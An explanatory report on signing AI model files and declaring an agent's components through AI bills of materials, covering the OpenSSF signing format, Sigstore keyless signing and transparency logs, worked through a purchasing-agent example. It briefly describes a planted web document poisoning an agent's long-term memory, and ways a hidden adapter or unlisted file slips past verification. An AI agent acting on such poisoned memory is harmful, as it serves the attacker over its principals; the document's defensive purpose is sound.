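# AI Bills of Materials and Signed Model Manifests as Declarations of What an AI Agent Is Made Of

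## What an agent is made of, and who declares it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling tools such as a web search or a payment service. A signed model manifest is a list of a model's files, each with a short value computed from its contents, under one digital signature. An AI bill of materials, or AI BOM, is a machine-readable description of an AI system's models, datasets and software, and how they relate. Both come from software supply-chain security, where they help companies that install other people's software know what they have received. The firm that runs an agent can also show them to outsiders to declare what the agent is made of.

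Suppose a small manufacturer needs forty laptops and hires a firm to run a purchasing agent for it. The agent asks a seller for a quote and then for thirty days' credit. Before agreeing, the seller asks what it is dealing with, and the firm that runs the agent answers:

- The agent uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone may download. Call it M.
- Around M runs version 2.4 of a named scaffold, the software that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps memory.
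- A fixed system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, limits the agent to 50,000 euros an order.
- The agent has three tools: one searches catalogues, one reads the manufacturer's stock list and one pays.

The firm attaches a signed manifest for M and an AI BOM for the whole agent. The seller cares what they declare because it may know how easily M can be talked into bad deals, and because the spending limit affects whether the manufacturer will honor the order. So it asks which of these four lines it can check for itself.

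### The parts that shape behaviour

M alone consists of several files. The weights are the numbers that training produced, often many gigabytes of them. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number that the model can process. Configuration files set the size and arrangement of the model's layers, and often also the template that turns a conversation into one string of text and the default amount of randomness in choosing the next word. Editing the template can change how M behaves even if the weights stay the same, which is one reason to treat the files as a unit. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection, because separately signed files can become inconsistent with one another and leave the user with many signatures to fetch and check. The coalition is an industry project under the standards consortium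 OASIS Open, with more than 40 partner companies according to *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

The scaffold, system prompt, tools and memory are added to the model M. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) instead divides an agent by function into a foundation model, a planning and reasoning module, a memory system, a tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the runtime that connects them. Not all of these correspond to files. Planning, for instance, uses the same weights as everything else M does, and text from the scaffold and system prompt steers it. A declaration can list files and name services, but it has no separate entry for how the agent plans.

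Memory is awkward to declare, and the operator's four-line answer left it out. Chu distinguishes the conversation in progress, stores that last one session, long-term stores and learned habits of tool use. He also describes how a document planted on the web could enter an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Even without an attack, two copies of the purchasing agent with the same model, scaffold, prompt and tools may treat the seller differently because one of them has a note about a late delivery.

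### Four roles, and who holds the files

The producer trains or modifies a model and publishes it. A hub, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or NVIDIA's NGC, stores and distributes models. The operator runs the agent and controls the machine or account it runs on. The counterparty, here the seller, deals with the agent and wants to know what it is made of.

| Part | Who makes it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
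| M's weights, tokenizer and configuration | The producer | The producer, the hub, the operator and anyone who downloads M |
| Scaffold, version 2.4 | An open-source project | Anyone can get the public version; the operator has its own copy, perhaps with changes |
| System prompt | The operator | The operator |
| Tools | The operator, and outside firms such as the payment company | The operator holds its own tool code and the descriptions that M reads; each outside firm holds the code of its service |
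| Memory | The agent, as it works | The operator |

The seller can therefore obtain its own copies of M and the public scaffold, but it sees only what the operator sends of the prompt, the tool descriptions and the memory.

The literature divides these roles somewhat differently. The Coalition for Secure AI writes about producers, consumers and distributors. Its consumer downloads a model and puts it to use, which is what the operator does in the laptop deal. The coalition advises consumers to verify as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory. That is good advice for an operator, but the seller cannot follow it because the disk is not the seller's. Chu names the operator as one of six classes of actor whose honesty a designer might doubt. The operator decides which tools the agent may use, which outside software it connects to and what it logs. But Chu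 is concerned with defending the agent, while the seller has to decide whether to believe what the operator says about it.

An operator that fine-tunes M, which means training it further on its own data, becomes a producer too. The resulting weights no longer match the original producer's manifest, and the coalition would have the operator sign the new model to extend the record of its lineage. More often, different parties hold the two roles. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) observes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that puts it into production. It adds that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its trainers intended.

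Signing is meant to let consumers use a model without having to trust the hub that hosts it. The coalition says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering the model, which is right for consumers who check the signature themselves. Those who rely on the hub to check it still have to trust the hub. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes leaving the check to the hub as a choice for each user's own trust model.

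### Digest, signature, certificate, signed statement

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added at the end, the digest begins ef537f25. According to the *Digital Fingerprint* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changing a single bit yields a completely different digest. Digests can't be strictly unique to the data, as the entry describes them, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest. If the operator raises the limit in the system prompt from 50,000 to 500,000 euros, the prompt's digest changes, and a seller that kept the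 old digest will notice if it sees the new one.

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone doesn't show who vouches for a file, but a digital signature does. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which others use to verify it. The definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry mostly agree that a signature shows that the data came from the holder of the key, that nobody has altered it since, and that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. The seller gets all of this if the operator signs the text of its system prompt. If somebody edits the limit on the way, verification fails, and if the order ends in a dispute, the seller can produce the signed text.

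A public key, however, is only a long number, and the seller needs to know whose it is. A certificate contains a public key and its owner's name, and a certification authority that both sides trust signs the pair to bind them together, according to NIST's *certificate* entry. For example, a certificate might tie a key to "Northgate Purchasing Ltd" until the end of March. If the seller's software receives a signature made with that key in February, it can link the signature to Northgate, but the certificate is not evidence that Northgate is honest.

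A signature placed directly on a file also leaves open what the signer meant by it. A producer's signature on M's weights could mean "we made this", "we tested this" or "this is fit for medical use". The two sides have to agree on the meaning beforehand, and *Software attestations*, from SLSA, a framework for securing how software gets built, points out that they then need a new set of keys for each additional meaning. A signed statement solves this problem. It has a subject, which is the artifact, usually identified by its digest; a predicate, which is the information about the artifact; and a signature over both. For example, a testing laboratory could sign the statement "The model with digest d7a8… scored 71 percent on benchmark T". SLSA calls this a software attestation and warns against confusing it with remote attestation, which is about machines, so this report uses the term "signed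 statement".

### Manifest, bill of materials, hardware attestation

A manifest identifies files. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives a very small example, in which an invented phone maker publishes the hash and version number of each software update with a signature. M's manifest is the same sort of object but longer, with an entry for every weights file, the tokenizer and the configuration. The seller can download M from the hub, recompute the digests and compare them with the manifest to check whether it has exactly the files the producer signed. The seller would not learn from the manifest what M is for or where it came from.

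A bill of materials records that information. The AI BOM in the laptop deal might record that M is a fine-tuned version of another model B, that its producer trained it on dataset D, that its licence allows commercial use and that scaffold 2.4 depends on certain libraries. The two documents overlap, since a BOM can also contain digests. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that SPDX, a standard BOM format, could also be used for a manifest, but prefers OpenSSF's narrower signing format because SPDX does more than a model signature needs.

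Both are documents, and the operator can send them from any machine, including one that has never loaded M. In hardware attestation, a key built into a chip signs a report of the software that the machine loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device that starts up in three stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. A verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which are those expected from a machine in good order. Someone, typically a party called an endorser, still has to vouch for the bottom layer. Above that layer, claims about a component normally come from the layer beneath it rather than from the component itself. In one of the document's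 examples, a bank's system refuses to transact with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state, and the seller is in nearly the same position. The purchasing agent's operator offers no such report, so the seller has only the operator's own account of its machine.

### Claims and claimants

The seller reads in the BOM that the producer trained M on dataset D, but knows only that somebody asserted this. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a scheme built on such assertions, which it calls the claimant model. The producer of an artifact signs claims about it. The consumer first decides whether it trusts the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature, and can believe the claim if the signature is valid. If the claim later proves false, the consumer lowers its trust in that identity. No step tests the claim itself, so the scheme depends almost entirely on choosing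 whom to trust. The coalition considers this an advantage because each organisation can set its own policy and react quickly to a compromise without strong formal systems.

It sorts claims into three kinds, and every one ends with the words "as attested by identity A":

- An integrity claim ties model X to a digest. M's manifest makes one for each file.
- A provenance claim is that process P, applied to inputs I, produced model X. "M came from fine-tuning B on dataset D" is one.
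- A property claim covers anything else, in the form "model X has property P". M's benchmark score is an example.

The signatures on all three kinds of claim look alike, but some claims are much easier for an outsider to check than others. The seller can check an integrity claim in an afternoon by downloading the files and hashing them. It can rerun a benchmark if it has the files, the test questions and the computing power, and should get about the same score. To check a provenance claim, it would need the producer's training records. Repeating the training would probably not help, since two runs on the same data seldom give identical weights. The coalition says signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It adds that a claim signed at the end of training does not give the same assurance as one signed at publication, because an insider could have tampered with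 the model in between.

The coalition took the model from developers of transparency logs, which are append-only records of signing events that anyone can search. The developers' version has more parts. In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software, a claimant makes a claim and a believer acts on it. A verifier can check whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts if it is false. The document's example is the certificate for a secure website. The certification authority claims it is authorized to certify a certain key for a certain domain, and the browser believes the claim and connects. Only the domain's owner can tell whether they requested the certificate, and the browser's maker can remove a misbehaving authority from its list of trusted authorities.

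In Google TrustFabric's example, a phone maker splits its claim about an update into parts and asks who can verify each one. Anybody can check that a version number occurs only once in the log, only the maker can say whether a given hash belongs to a genuine release, and an outside security company looks for malware. The operator's answer to the seller can be split the same way, and most of its parts have a possible verifier. The exception is the most important claim, that the agent now asking for credit runs M under this scaffold and this prompt. This claim also does not fit well into the coalition's three kinds, which all describe a model, because it describes a process on the operator's own machine. The coalition expects its approach to extend to datasets and agents once the software exists. Trillian's documentation requires a claim to be falsifiable, and this one is, since somebody with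 access to the machine could show it to be false. Without hardware attestation, however, the only party who could do so is the operator, who is also the claimant.

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* treats it as normal that a believer cannot verify a claim and acts on trust, as a bar does when it lets a customer run a tab. It also lists reasons claimants make false claims, and most of them apply to the operator. The operator might have moved to a newer model and forgotten to update the BOM, or it might be running a cheaper model than it declared to save money. Somebody might also have stolen its signing key or pressured one of its staff.

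Trillian describes two strategies for the believer. Under "trust but verify", the believer acts on the claim at once and relies on a verifier to catch false claims afterwards. Under "verify before use", it waits for the claim to be verified before acting. The choice depends on how much the believer stands to lose and how good the claimant's reputation is. If the manufacturer pays for the forty laptops in advance, the seller can accept the operator's declaration and lose little if it is wrong. If the seller gives thirty days' credit on 50,000 euros, it could lose much more, but it has no verifier to wait for.

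## Signing a model's files: the OpenSSF format

Suppose the manifest the operator attached for M uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which covers all of a model's files with one signature. The format comes from a signing library developed over about a year by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, among others. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the library's first stable release on April 4, 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. On June 25, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published its signature format as a standard that other programs can implement, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

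Version 1.1.1 of the library dates from October 10, 2025, and Sigstore's online documentation still described that version in June 2026. The project classifies the library as alpha software on its Python package page, Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025).

### From a folder to a signed bundle

Suppose M consists of three files: config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors, which holds the weights in the common safetensors format. The producer runs the library on the folder, and the library hashes each file. The digests, invented here and much shorter than real ones, are aa11 for the configuration, bb22 for the weights and cc33 for the tokenizer.

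According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the library hashes whole files with SHA-256 by default. The signer can instead have it split each file into shards, which are one billion bytes each by default. Sharding lets several processor cores hash a file at once, but it makes the list to be signed longer. A 3.5 GB weights file, for example, gives four entries instead of one. If the signer picks BLAKE3, a newer hash function that already spreads its work over many cores, the library skips the sharding.

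Sigstore expects hashing to be the slowest step and to take time in proportion to the model's size, but gives no timings. As a rough guide, a machine that hashes 1 GB a second needs 140 seconds for 140 GB of weights. Eight cores working on separate shards might need about 18 seconds if the disk keeps up. Downloading the same weights over a one-gigabit line takes almost 19 minutes, so hashing would add little time for a seller that wanted to check M.

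The library writes the digests into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. The statement has a subject and a predicate, like the signed statements in the previous section, and a field that gives the predicate's type. For M it looks roughly like this:

```
subject          M, root digest 7e07
predicate type   model signature, version 1.0
predicate        hashing: whole files, SHA-256
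                 ignored: .git, .github, .gitattributes, .gitignore
                 config.json          aa11
                 model.safetensors    bb22
                 tokenizer.json       cc33
```

The root digest stands for the whole model. To compute it, the library sorts the files by name, joins their digests end to end and hashes the result, so 7e07 is the SHA-256 digest of aa11, bb22 and cc33 joined in that order.

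Sigstore's descriptions are inconsistent about where the list of files belongs. The package page describes the subjects as the pairs of file path and digest. The reference documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, describes a custom predicate that identifies all the model's components. Ralph Bean (ralphbean), a Red Hat engineer who contributes to the library, also gives the model's root hash as the subject in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. The layout shown here follows Bean and the reference documentation because general in-toto tools match a statement to an artifact purely by the digest in its subject. M's tokenizer is probably identical in dozens of fine-tuned versions of M, so if every file were a subject, a tool given only that tokenizer would match it to the statement about M.

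Next, the library puts the statement into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which contains the statement, a label for its type and the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the envelope avoids the need for separate manifest and signature files. The signature covers both the type label and the statement, so nobody can take bytes that the producer signed as one kind of document and present them as another.

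The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, which gives a verifier what it needs to check the signature. This is a public key or a certificate and, if the producer signed through Sigstore, details of the entry in a public log. The library writes a bundle whichever signing method the producer uses, so a single program can read them all. It saves the bundle beside the model in a separate file named model.sig. Because the signature is detached in this way, the producer doesn't have to alter or repackage the weights.

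### Checking the files against the signature

The seller downloads M's folder and model.sig from the hub and runs the library's verify command. It has to supply the identity or public key that it expects of the signer, because Sigstore sees no sensible default for that. The library then goes through four steps:

1. It checks the signature on the envelope against the expected signer.
2. It reads the signed list of files out of the statement.
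3. It hashes the seller's own files with the settings that the producer used, which it can read from the signature.
4. It compares the two lists and accepts the model only if they match.

| What somebody did to the folder | What the library finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aa11, bb22, cc33 | Pass |
| Edited config.json | ee55 where the list has aa11 | Fail |
| Deleted tokenizer.json | Two files where the list has three | Fail |
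| Added chat_template.jinja | A fourth file, ff66, that is not on the list | Fail, unless the seller tells the library to skip unlisted files |
| Edited .gitattributes | aa11, bb22, cc33 | Pass, because the library ignores that file |

An attacker who edits config.json could also write ee55 into the list, but then the signature would no longer match the statement and the first step would fail. The attacker could instead produce a valid signature by signing the altered list with a different key. The seller would catch this only by checking that the signer is the producer.

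Red Hat signed and verified IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model, then deleted config.json and tried to verify it again. The second check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The wording is a little misleading, because the deletion did not change the signature, which is stored in a separate file. The check failed because the signed list of files no longer matched the files on disk.

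Verification can fail without an attack. IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users of the Granite models to download the weights with Git LFS, an extension for large files to the version-control system Git, and to make sure they have not added, removed or modified anything. Someone who skips the download has short placeholder files instead of the weights, and the digests of these files match none on the list.

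A pass also doesn't mean that M is up to date. If somebody replaces the folder and its signature with the producer's previous release, verification still passes, because the producer did sign those files. The operator could also attach a valid manifest for last year's M. The seller has to find out separately which release is current.

### Ignored files, extra files and the root digest

The four paths that the library ignores by default all belong to Git or GitHub. A signer can exclude more. Sigstore gives README.md as an example, and intends the option for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the signer won't distribute. But the library doesn't check that an excluded file is harmless. If a producer excluded a configuration file by mistake, the signature would still verify after someone changed that file, so the seller should read the exclusions too. The library also stops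 with an error if it finds a symbolic link, which is an entry in the folder that points to a file elsewhere, unless the user allows such links.

The hashing code can also process only a given set of files and ignore the rest of the folder. *Model Transparency Go* (sampras343), a version of the library in Go, includes a flag for ignoring unsigned files during verification. With that flag on, a folder containing the added chat template in the table would pass verification. Loading software often picks up optional files by name, and a new template changes how M reads every conversation. Ignoring unsigned files is therefore safe only if the program that loads the model never opens them.

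Rejecting every extra file causes trouble for people who want to add signed statements to a model after its release. A hub might add its own signature, for example, and a company's quality team might add test results. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the model's signature should not cover the files that hold these statements. If the signature covers a single file that collects all the statements, every addition breaks the signature. Bean concedes that somebody could then delete a statement without the signature failing, but answers that consumers who need a certain statement can refuse any model that lacks it.

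Bean also thinks that statements in separate files would cause no problem, but that seems right only if the verifier skips unlisted files, which the library does not do by default. In *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, Bean (2025) proposed a change that would automatically leave such files out of the signature if their names end in .sig or .sigstore.json, or if they are named claims.jsonl. In April 2026 the project's working group put the change on hold until Maruseac could propose a general rule for exclusions.

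The project has also moved between two ideas of how much the signature should contain. In June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues wanted to add the sources of training data, the hardware used and compliance information to the signed format. Bean would put all that in separate statements. For now the signature on M contains only what the Coalition for Secure AI calls integrity claims. The operator writes its AI BOM after the producer has signed M, so the producer's signature can't cover the BOM and the operator has to sign it.

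The root digest is a convenient way for a separate statement to refer to the whole model. A testing laboratory can put 7e07 in the subject of its own statement, and the operator can quote it in the BOM. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a fork of the library, has a command that prints the digest without signing anything. But the root digest depends on the hashing settings as well as the files, so hashing M in shards gives a different digest even though M's files are the same.

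The root digest also covers the files' contents but not their names, which only affect the sort order. If somebody renames config.json to config.old, the files still sort in the same order, so the root digest stays at 7e07. The full check catches the change because the signed list includes the names, but a seller that compared only root digests would miss it.

### Four versions that users might still call M

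A digest identifies an exact sequence of bytes, but people use a model's name more loosely. The operator could therefore write "M" in its declaration in good faith while running something that the producer's manifest doesn't describe.

A quantised copy of M stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This shrinks the weights file to about a quarter of its size and completely changes its digest. The copy usually answers much as M does, but not always, so what the seller knows about how easily M gets talked into bad deals may not apply to the copy. The seller can't judge this from the new digest, which resembles M's no more than an unrelated model's would. Either M's producer or whoever made the copy therefore has to sign the quantised files as well. Sharif proposes signatures for both full-precision and quantised weights in an Internet-Draft,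 which is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and was due to expire on October 2, 2026.

A fine-tuned M doesn't match the producer's manifest either, but the tokenizer and configuration often stay the same, so the seller might see aa11 and cc33 on the fine-tuned model's list beside an unfamiliar digest for the weights. The comparison can be more informative for a large model, because producers usually split its weights over many files. If a fine-tuner trained only the last few layers and kept the same split, the files that hold the earlier layers keep their old digests, which is strong evidence that the new model came from M. This evidence is lost if the training changed every layer.

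The weights can also get a new digest when no number in them has changed. To run M in llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, a user first converts model.safetensors to a format named GGUF. Even when the conversion keeps every weight as it was, the bytes are arranged differently, so verification fails. Splitting model.safetensors into two files has the same effect. Sigstore has suggested that future releases might hash individual tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, to save time on very large models. Tensor digests would survive a new split and perhaps some conversions, but they would still change with quantisation and with most fine-tuning.

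With an adapter, M's digests stay the same while its behaviour changes. An adapter is a small file of adjustments that the software applies to a model's weights as it runs. In the common kind known as LoRA, a layer keeps its original weight matrix W and the fine-tuner trains two thin matrices, B and A. The running model then uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, the adapter adds only about 131,000, which is less than one percent. That can be enough to change how the purchasing agent bargains. Yet W is still on the disk exactly as the producer signed it, and M's manifest verifies.

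The library checks only M's folder, so it detects the adapter only if the operator keeps it there. In that case, the default check fails because the adapter is an unlisted file. The check can also miss quantisation, since some software reads the full weights from disk and reduces them to 4 bits only as it loads them into memory.

An OMS manifest can list several related artifacts, so an honest operator can easily declare the adapter by signing a new manifest that lists it with M's three files. The seller compares the digests of those three files with the producer's manifest, sees that they match, and learns that the operator has added something. A dishonest operator just sends the producer's manifest, and the seller can't tell from it that there is an adapter.

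### Why the designers did not use an existing format

The simplest alternative is to sign every file separately, as some Linux distributions do with their software packages. If the producer signs two versions of M this way, somebody could combine the tokenizer from version 1 with the weights from version 2. Every signature would be valid, although the producer never meant those files to run together. A single signature over the list also covers the combination of files.

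A producer could also fix the combination of files by packing the whole model into one file and signing it, as operating system publishers do with installation images. Red Hat objects that a small edit then forces the producer to sign and distribute the entire package again. It also objects that verifying the package means loading all of it into memory, but this is overstated because a program can hash a file piece by piece, and the OMS library itself reads 1 MB at a time.

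The point about edits is stronger, but part of it applies to OMS too. A change to config.json voids M's signature, and the producer must sign a new list. But users who already have model.safetensors need to download only the new configuration and signature. Red Hat also wants consumers to be able to check only the parts they load. The list allows this in principle, since each file has its own digest, but by default the library treats an absent file as a failure, as it did in Red Hat's test.

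C2PA is a standard for signed provenance records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, used mainly for images, video and sound. A C2PA manifest can record which tool made a picture and which earlier pictures went into it. Maruseac and colleagues don't compare OMS with C2PA in either announcement, so their reasons for not using it have to be inferred from the aims they state for OMS. They wanted to leave the model's files untouched, and a C2PA manifest is usually embedded in the file it describes, although the standard also allows a separate one. They also wanted signers to be able to use whatever keys they already had, including keys without a certificate, while C2PA requires certificates. However, C2PA can record that one item came from another, and the OMS signature has no field for recording that M is a fine-tuned version of B.

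Container formats are the closest alternative to OMS. A container image, the usual package for server software, has a manifest that lists the digest of each layer, and the manifest's own digest identifies the whole image, a structure much like that of OMS. ModelPack, which the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) presents as a vendor-neutral standard, applies container-style packaging to AI models to move them from formats that single vendors control to one that works with existing server software. The drawback of container formats for signing is that someone has to package the model first. A layer is often an archive of many files, and its digest is that of the archive, so packing the same files differently changes the digest. With OMS, a user can verify an ordinary folder where it is.

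In practice, people are combining model signing with container storage. Bean recommends storing each model as a container artifact with its original files as layers, and keeping signatures outside the artifact but linked to it, so that adding one doesn't change the digest that identifies the model. The securesign fork can sign a model in a container registry and check that a local folder matches it. The version by sampras343 can sign from the container manifest alone, without the model's files on disk. This avoids a large download, but the signer vouches for digests without computing them from the weights.

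If the operator runs M from a container and the seller has the plain files from the hub, their digests match only if each file is its own layer. If the operator's staff packed all three files into one archive, the container's manifest contains none of the digests aa11, bb22 and cc33, so the seller can't tell from it that M is inside.

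## Who signed: keys, Sigstore identities and the public log

To verify M, the seller has to tell the library whose signature to expect. A signer identity is whatever a verifier can tie a signature to, such as a public key, an organisation's name in a certificate or a Google account. Suppose a company named Fennel Labs produced M. If the signature on M matches Fennel's identity, somebody who controlled that identity signed the files. The seller still doesn't know whether the signer was supposed to have access to that identity, or whether Fennel trains its models carefully. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states the same limit for its own service, and adds that each verifier needs a policy on which identities to trust.

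### Three ways to identify a signer

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Fennel can sign with a bare key, with a certificate or, by default, through Sigstore (keyless signing). The three methods differ in what the seller must know before it starts.

| Method | What the seller must already know | What Fennel must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Fennel's exact public key | The private key, for as long as anyone relies on it |
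| Organisation certificate | A certification authority it trusts, and the name Fennel has in the certificate | The private key, until the certificate expires |
| Keyless | The account or build process that Fennel signs with, the provider that vouches for it, and Sigstore's own public keys | The account or build process |

A bare key is the simplest option to use, but it is the hardest for strangers to link to its owner. If the operator sends Fennel's supposed public key along with the manifest, the seller learns only that the manifest and the key match, which would also be true if the operator had made both. The seller needs to get the key from somewhere the operator can't alter. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that most newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing public keys.

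With a certificate, the seller trusts the certification authority and doesn't need Fennel's key in advance. But Fennel still has to guard a private key for months or years, and a thief who copies it can sign as Fennel.

Keyless signing uses a key that lasts only minutes and that nobody has to store. The seller needs to know only a name, such as release@fennel.example, which Fennel can print in its documentation.

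### Keyless signing in order

Suppose an engineer at Fennel signs M on March 3 at two in the afternoon.

1. The engineer logs in with the account release@fennel.example at Google, which acts as the identity provider. The login uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind "Log in with Google" buttons. Google returns a signed token that names the account.
2. The library generates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to release@fennel.example and names Google as the issuer of the login. Say the certificate is valid from 14:00 to 14:10. Fulcio also publishes it in a log of certificates.
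3. The library signs the statement about M with the private key, which it never writes to disk and never sends to Sigstore.
4. The library sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log for signatures. Rekor adds an entry with a signed time, 14:02.
5. Rekor supplies a proof of inclusion, which shows that the entry is in the log. The library stores it in the bundle with the signature and the certificate.

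An automated build can do the same without a person. If Fennel signs from GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts, GitHub issues a token to the build script, called a workflow. The identity in the certificate is then the workflow's address, made up of the repository's owner and name, the workflow file and the branch.

The proof in step 5 is short because Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each digest covers the two below it. For a log of four entries with digests h1 to h4, and with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values:

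h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)

h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

If M is the third entry, its proof consists of h4 and h12. The seller's software computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the root that Rekor signed. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion entries needs only 30 digests, or about a kilobyte. Rekor can't quietly alter the third entry, because the root would change and anyone who had kept the old root could show the difference.

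The seller can still verify M in June, long after the certificate expired, because the signed time of 14:02 falls within the certificate's ten minutes. Somebody who recovered the private key in June could not use it to make a signature that passes, because Rekor would record that signature as made in June.

The seller now depends on several parties besides Fennel. Sigstore works through what an attacker could do with control of each:

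| What the attacker controls | What it can do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fennel's account | Sign anything that verifiers accept from that account | Fennel, if it watches the logs |
| The identity provider | Sign as any account at that provider | The account holders, if they watch |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone | The same people |
| Rekor | Make a signature from an expired certificate look timely, or deny that a valid entry exists | Monitors that compare copies of the log |

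Sigstore distributes its services' public keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering software updates securely. Sigstore's *Security model* describes five keyholders from different companies and universities at the top level of this system. An attacker who took over that level could impersonate every Sigstore service.

Yan-Cheng Chang argued in a preprint that most of this machinery is unnecessary. A signer could put its public key into the login token, so that Google's signature on the token would replace Fulcio's certificate, and an ordinary timestamping service could replace Rekor. Sigstore replied that most providers don't let users put arbitrary values into tokens, that tokens can contain private data, and that providers discard old signing keys, so nobody could check old tokens. These seem like good reasons to keep something like Fulcio. The case for Rekor is weaker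 for signers who don't want a public record, and Sigstore itself offers a timestamping service for proprietary files.

This affects the operator, Northgate, which has to sign its own AI BOM. If it used the public service, anyone could see its email address and the time of signing. The library also works with a private Sigstore installation, but if Northgate runs that installation, it controls the certification authority, the log and the clock. The seller would then learn little more from the signature than from one made with a bare key.

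### The expected identity and its issuer

Anyone with a Google account can download M, edit the weights, sign the result and put the new bundle beside the files. The certificate is real, Rekor has the entry and the digests match, so the seller's software will accept the bundle if it accepts any valid signature. Sigstore's Go library requires programmers who skip the identity check to choose an option with "Unsafe" in its name, because, as Sigstore explains there, verifying the bundle alone is not enough.

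The seller must also name the issuer, because an email address doesn't show who verified it. Fulcio accepts logins from Google, GitHub and Microsoft, among others. If a stranger tricks one of them into issuing a token for release@fennel.example, Fulcio will certify the stranger's key under Fennel's address. A seller that accepts only Google as the issuer is exposed to this attack only if Google fails. Naming the issuer adds less protection when a workflow signs, because the workflow's address already shows that it runs on GitHub. The seller still has to name the right one, and Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* lists different issuers for people who log in with GitHub and for GitHub's workflows.

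Some tools let the verifier give a pattern instead of an exact identity, which is convenient if Fennel signs from several workflows, but a pattern is easy to get wrong. One that accepts every GitHub owner whose name begins with "fennel" also accepts "fennel-models", which anybody could have registered. One of Sigstore's examples uses a pattern that includes the full owner and repository name and the slash after it, so it accepts only workflows in that repository.

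Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* tells producers to publish the expected values in a place that only trusted people can change, and gives the Python Software Foundation as an example. The foundation publishes a table that lists the release manager's email address and the issuer for each signed release. The seller should look for Fennel's equivalent on Fennel's own website. A model's description page on a hub is a worse place, because someone who takes over Fennel's hub account could replace the weights, the signature and the stated identity together. For the AI BOM, the seller could ask the manufacturer which address Northgate signs with, since the manufacturer hired Northgate.

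Much software doesn't check signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated a hacked repository for 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install software components. Only two verified the integrity of every package they downloaded. Signatures were common, but the programs often skipped the check or had no code for it. Signing a model likewise doesn't protect an operator who never runs the verify command.

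### What the log adds

If Fennel signs with a bare key, it cannot tell that a thief is signing in its name until somebody shows it a forged signature. With keyless signing, a forged signature is useless unless it is in Rekor, where Fennel can find it. If Fennel released one model in March and the log has two entries for release@fennel.example that month, Fennel knows that something is wrong, even if the second model has gone to only one victim.

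Google overstates the log's protection when it says the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models under the same name. A thief could still sign a special version in the seller's name. The log would make the extra signature visible, but someone would have to check the log for it.

Sigstore leaves it to users, not Fulcio, to watch for certificates issued in their names. It says that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. It provides a monitoring program, rekor-monitor, which can run on GitHub. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) reports on the security firm's work to make the program ready for production use. At that point, each signer still had to set up its own monitor, and Trail of Bits described a hosted alert service as a next step.

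The seller can search the log too, but it learns less than Fennel does because it doesn't know which signatures Fennel meant to make. A newer entry from Fennel's address might be for a replacement for M or for a different product. The entry contains a digest and a signature, not the model, and the seller can't tell from the digest alone whether the model was sabotaged.

### Look-alikes and insiders

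Suppose somebody registers "fennel-1abs", with the numeral one in place of the letter l, and signs an altered M. Fulcio rightly issues the certificate, because the name belongs to that person. A program that compares names exactly will reject the signature, but someone who copies the name from a fraudulent web page won't notice the difference. Sigstore suggests that researchers could search the log for look-alike signers, as they already search the public logs of website certificates for phishing domains.

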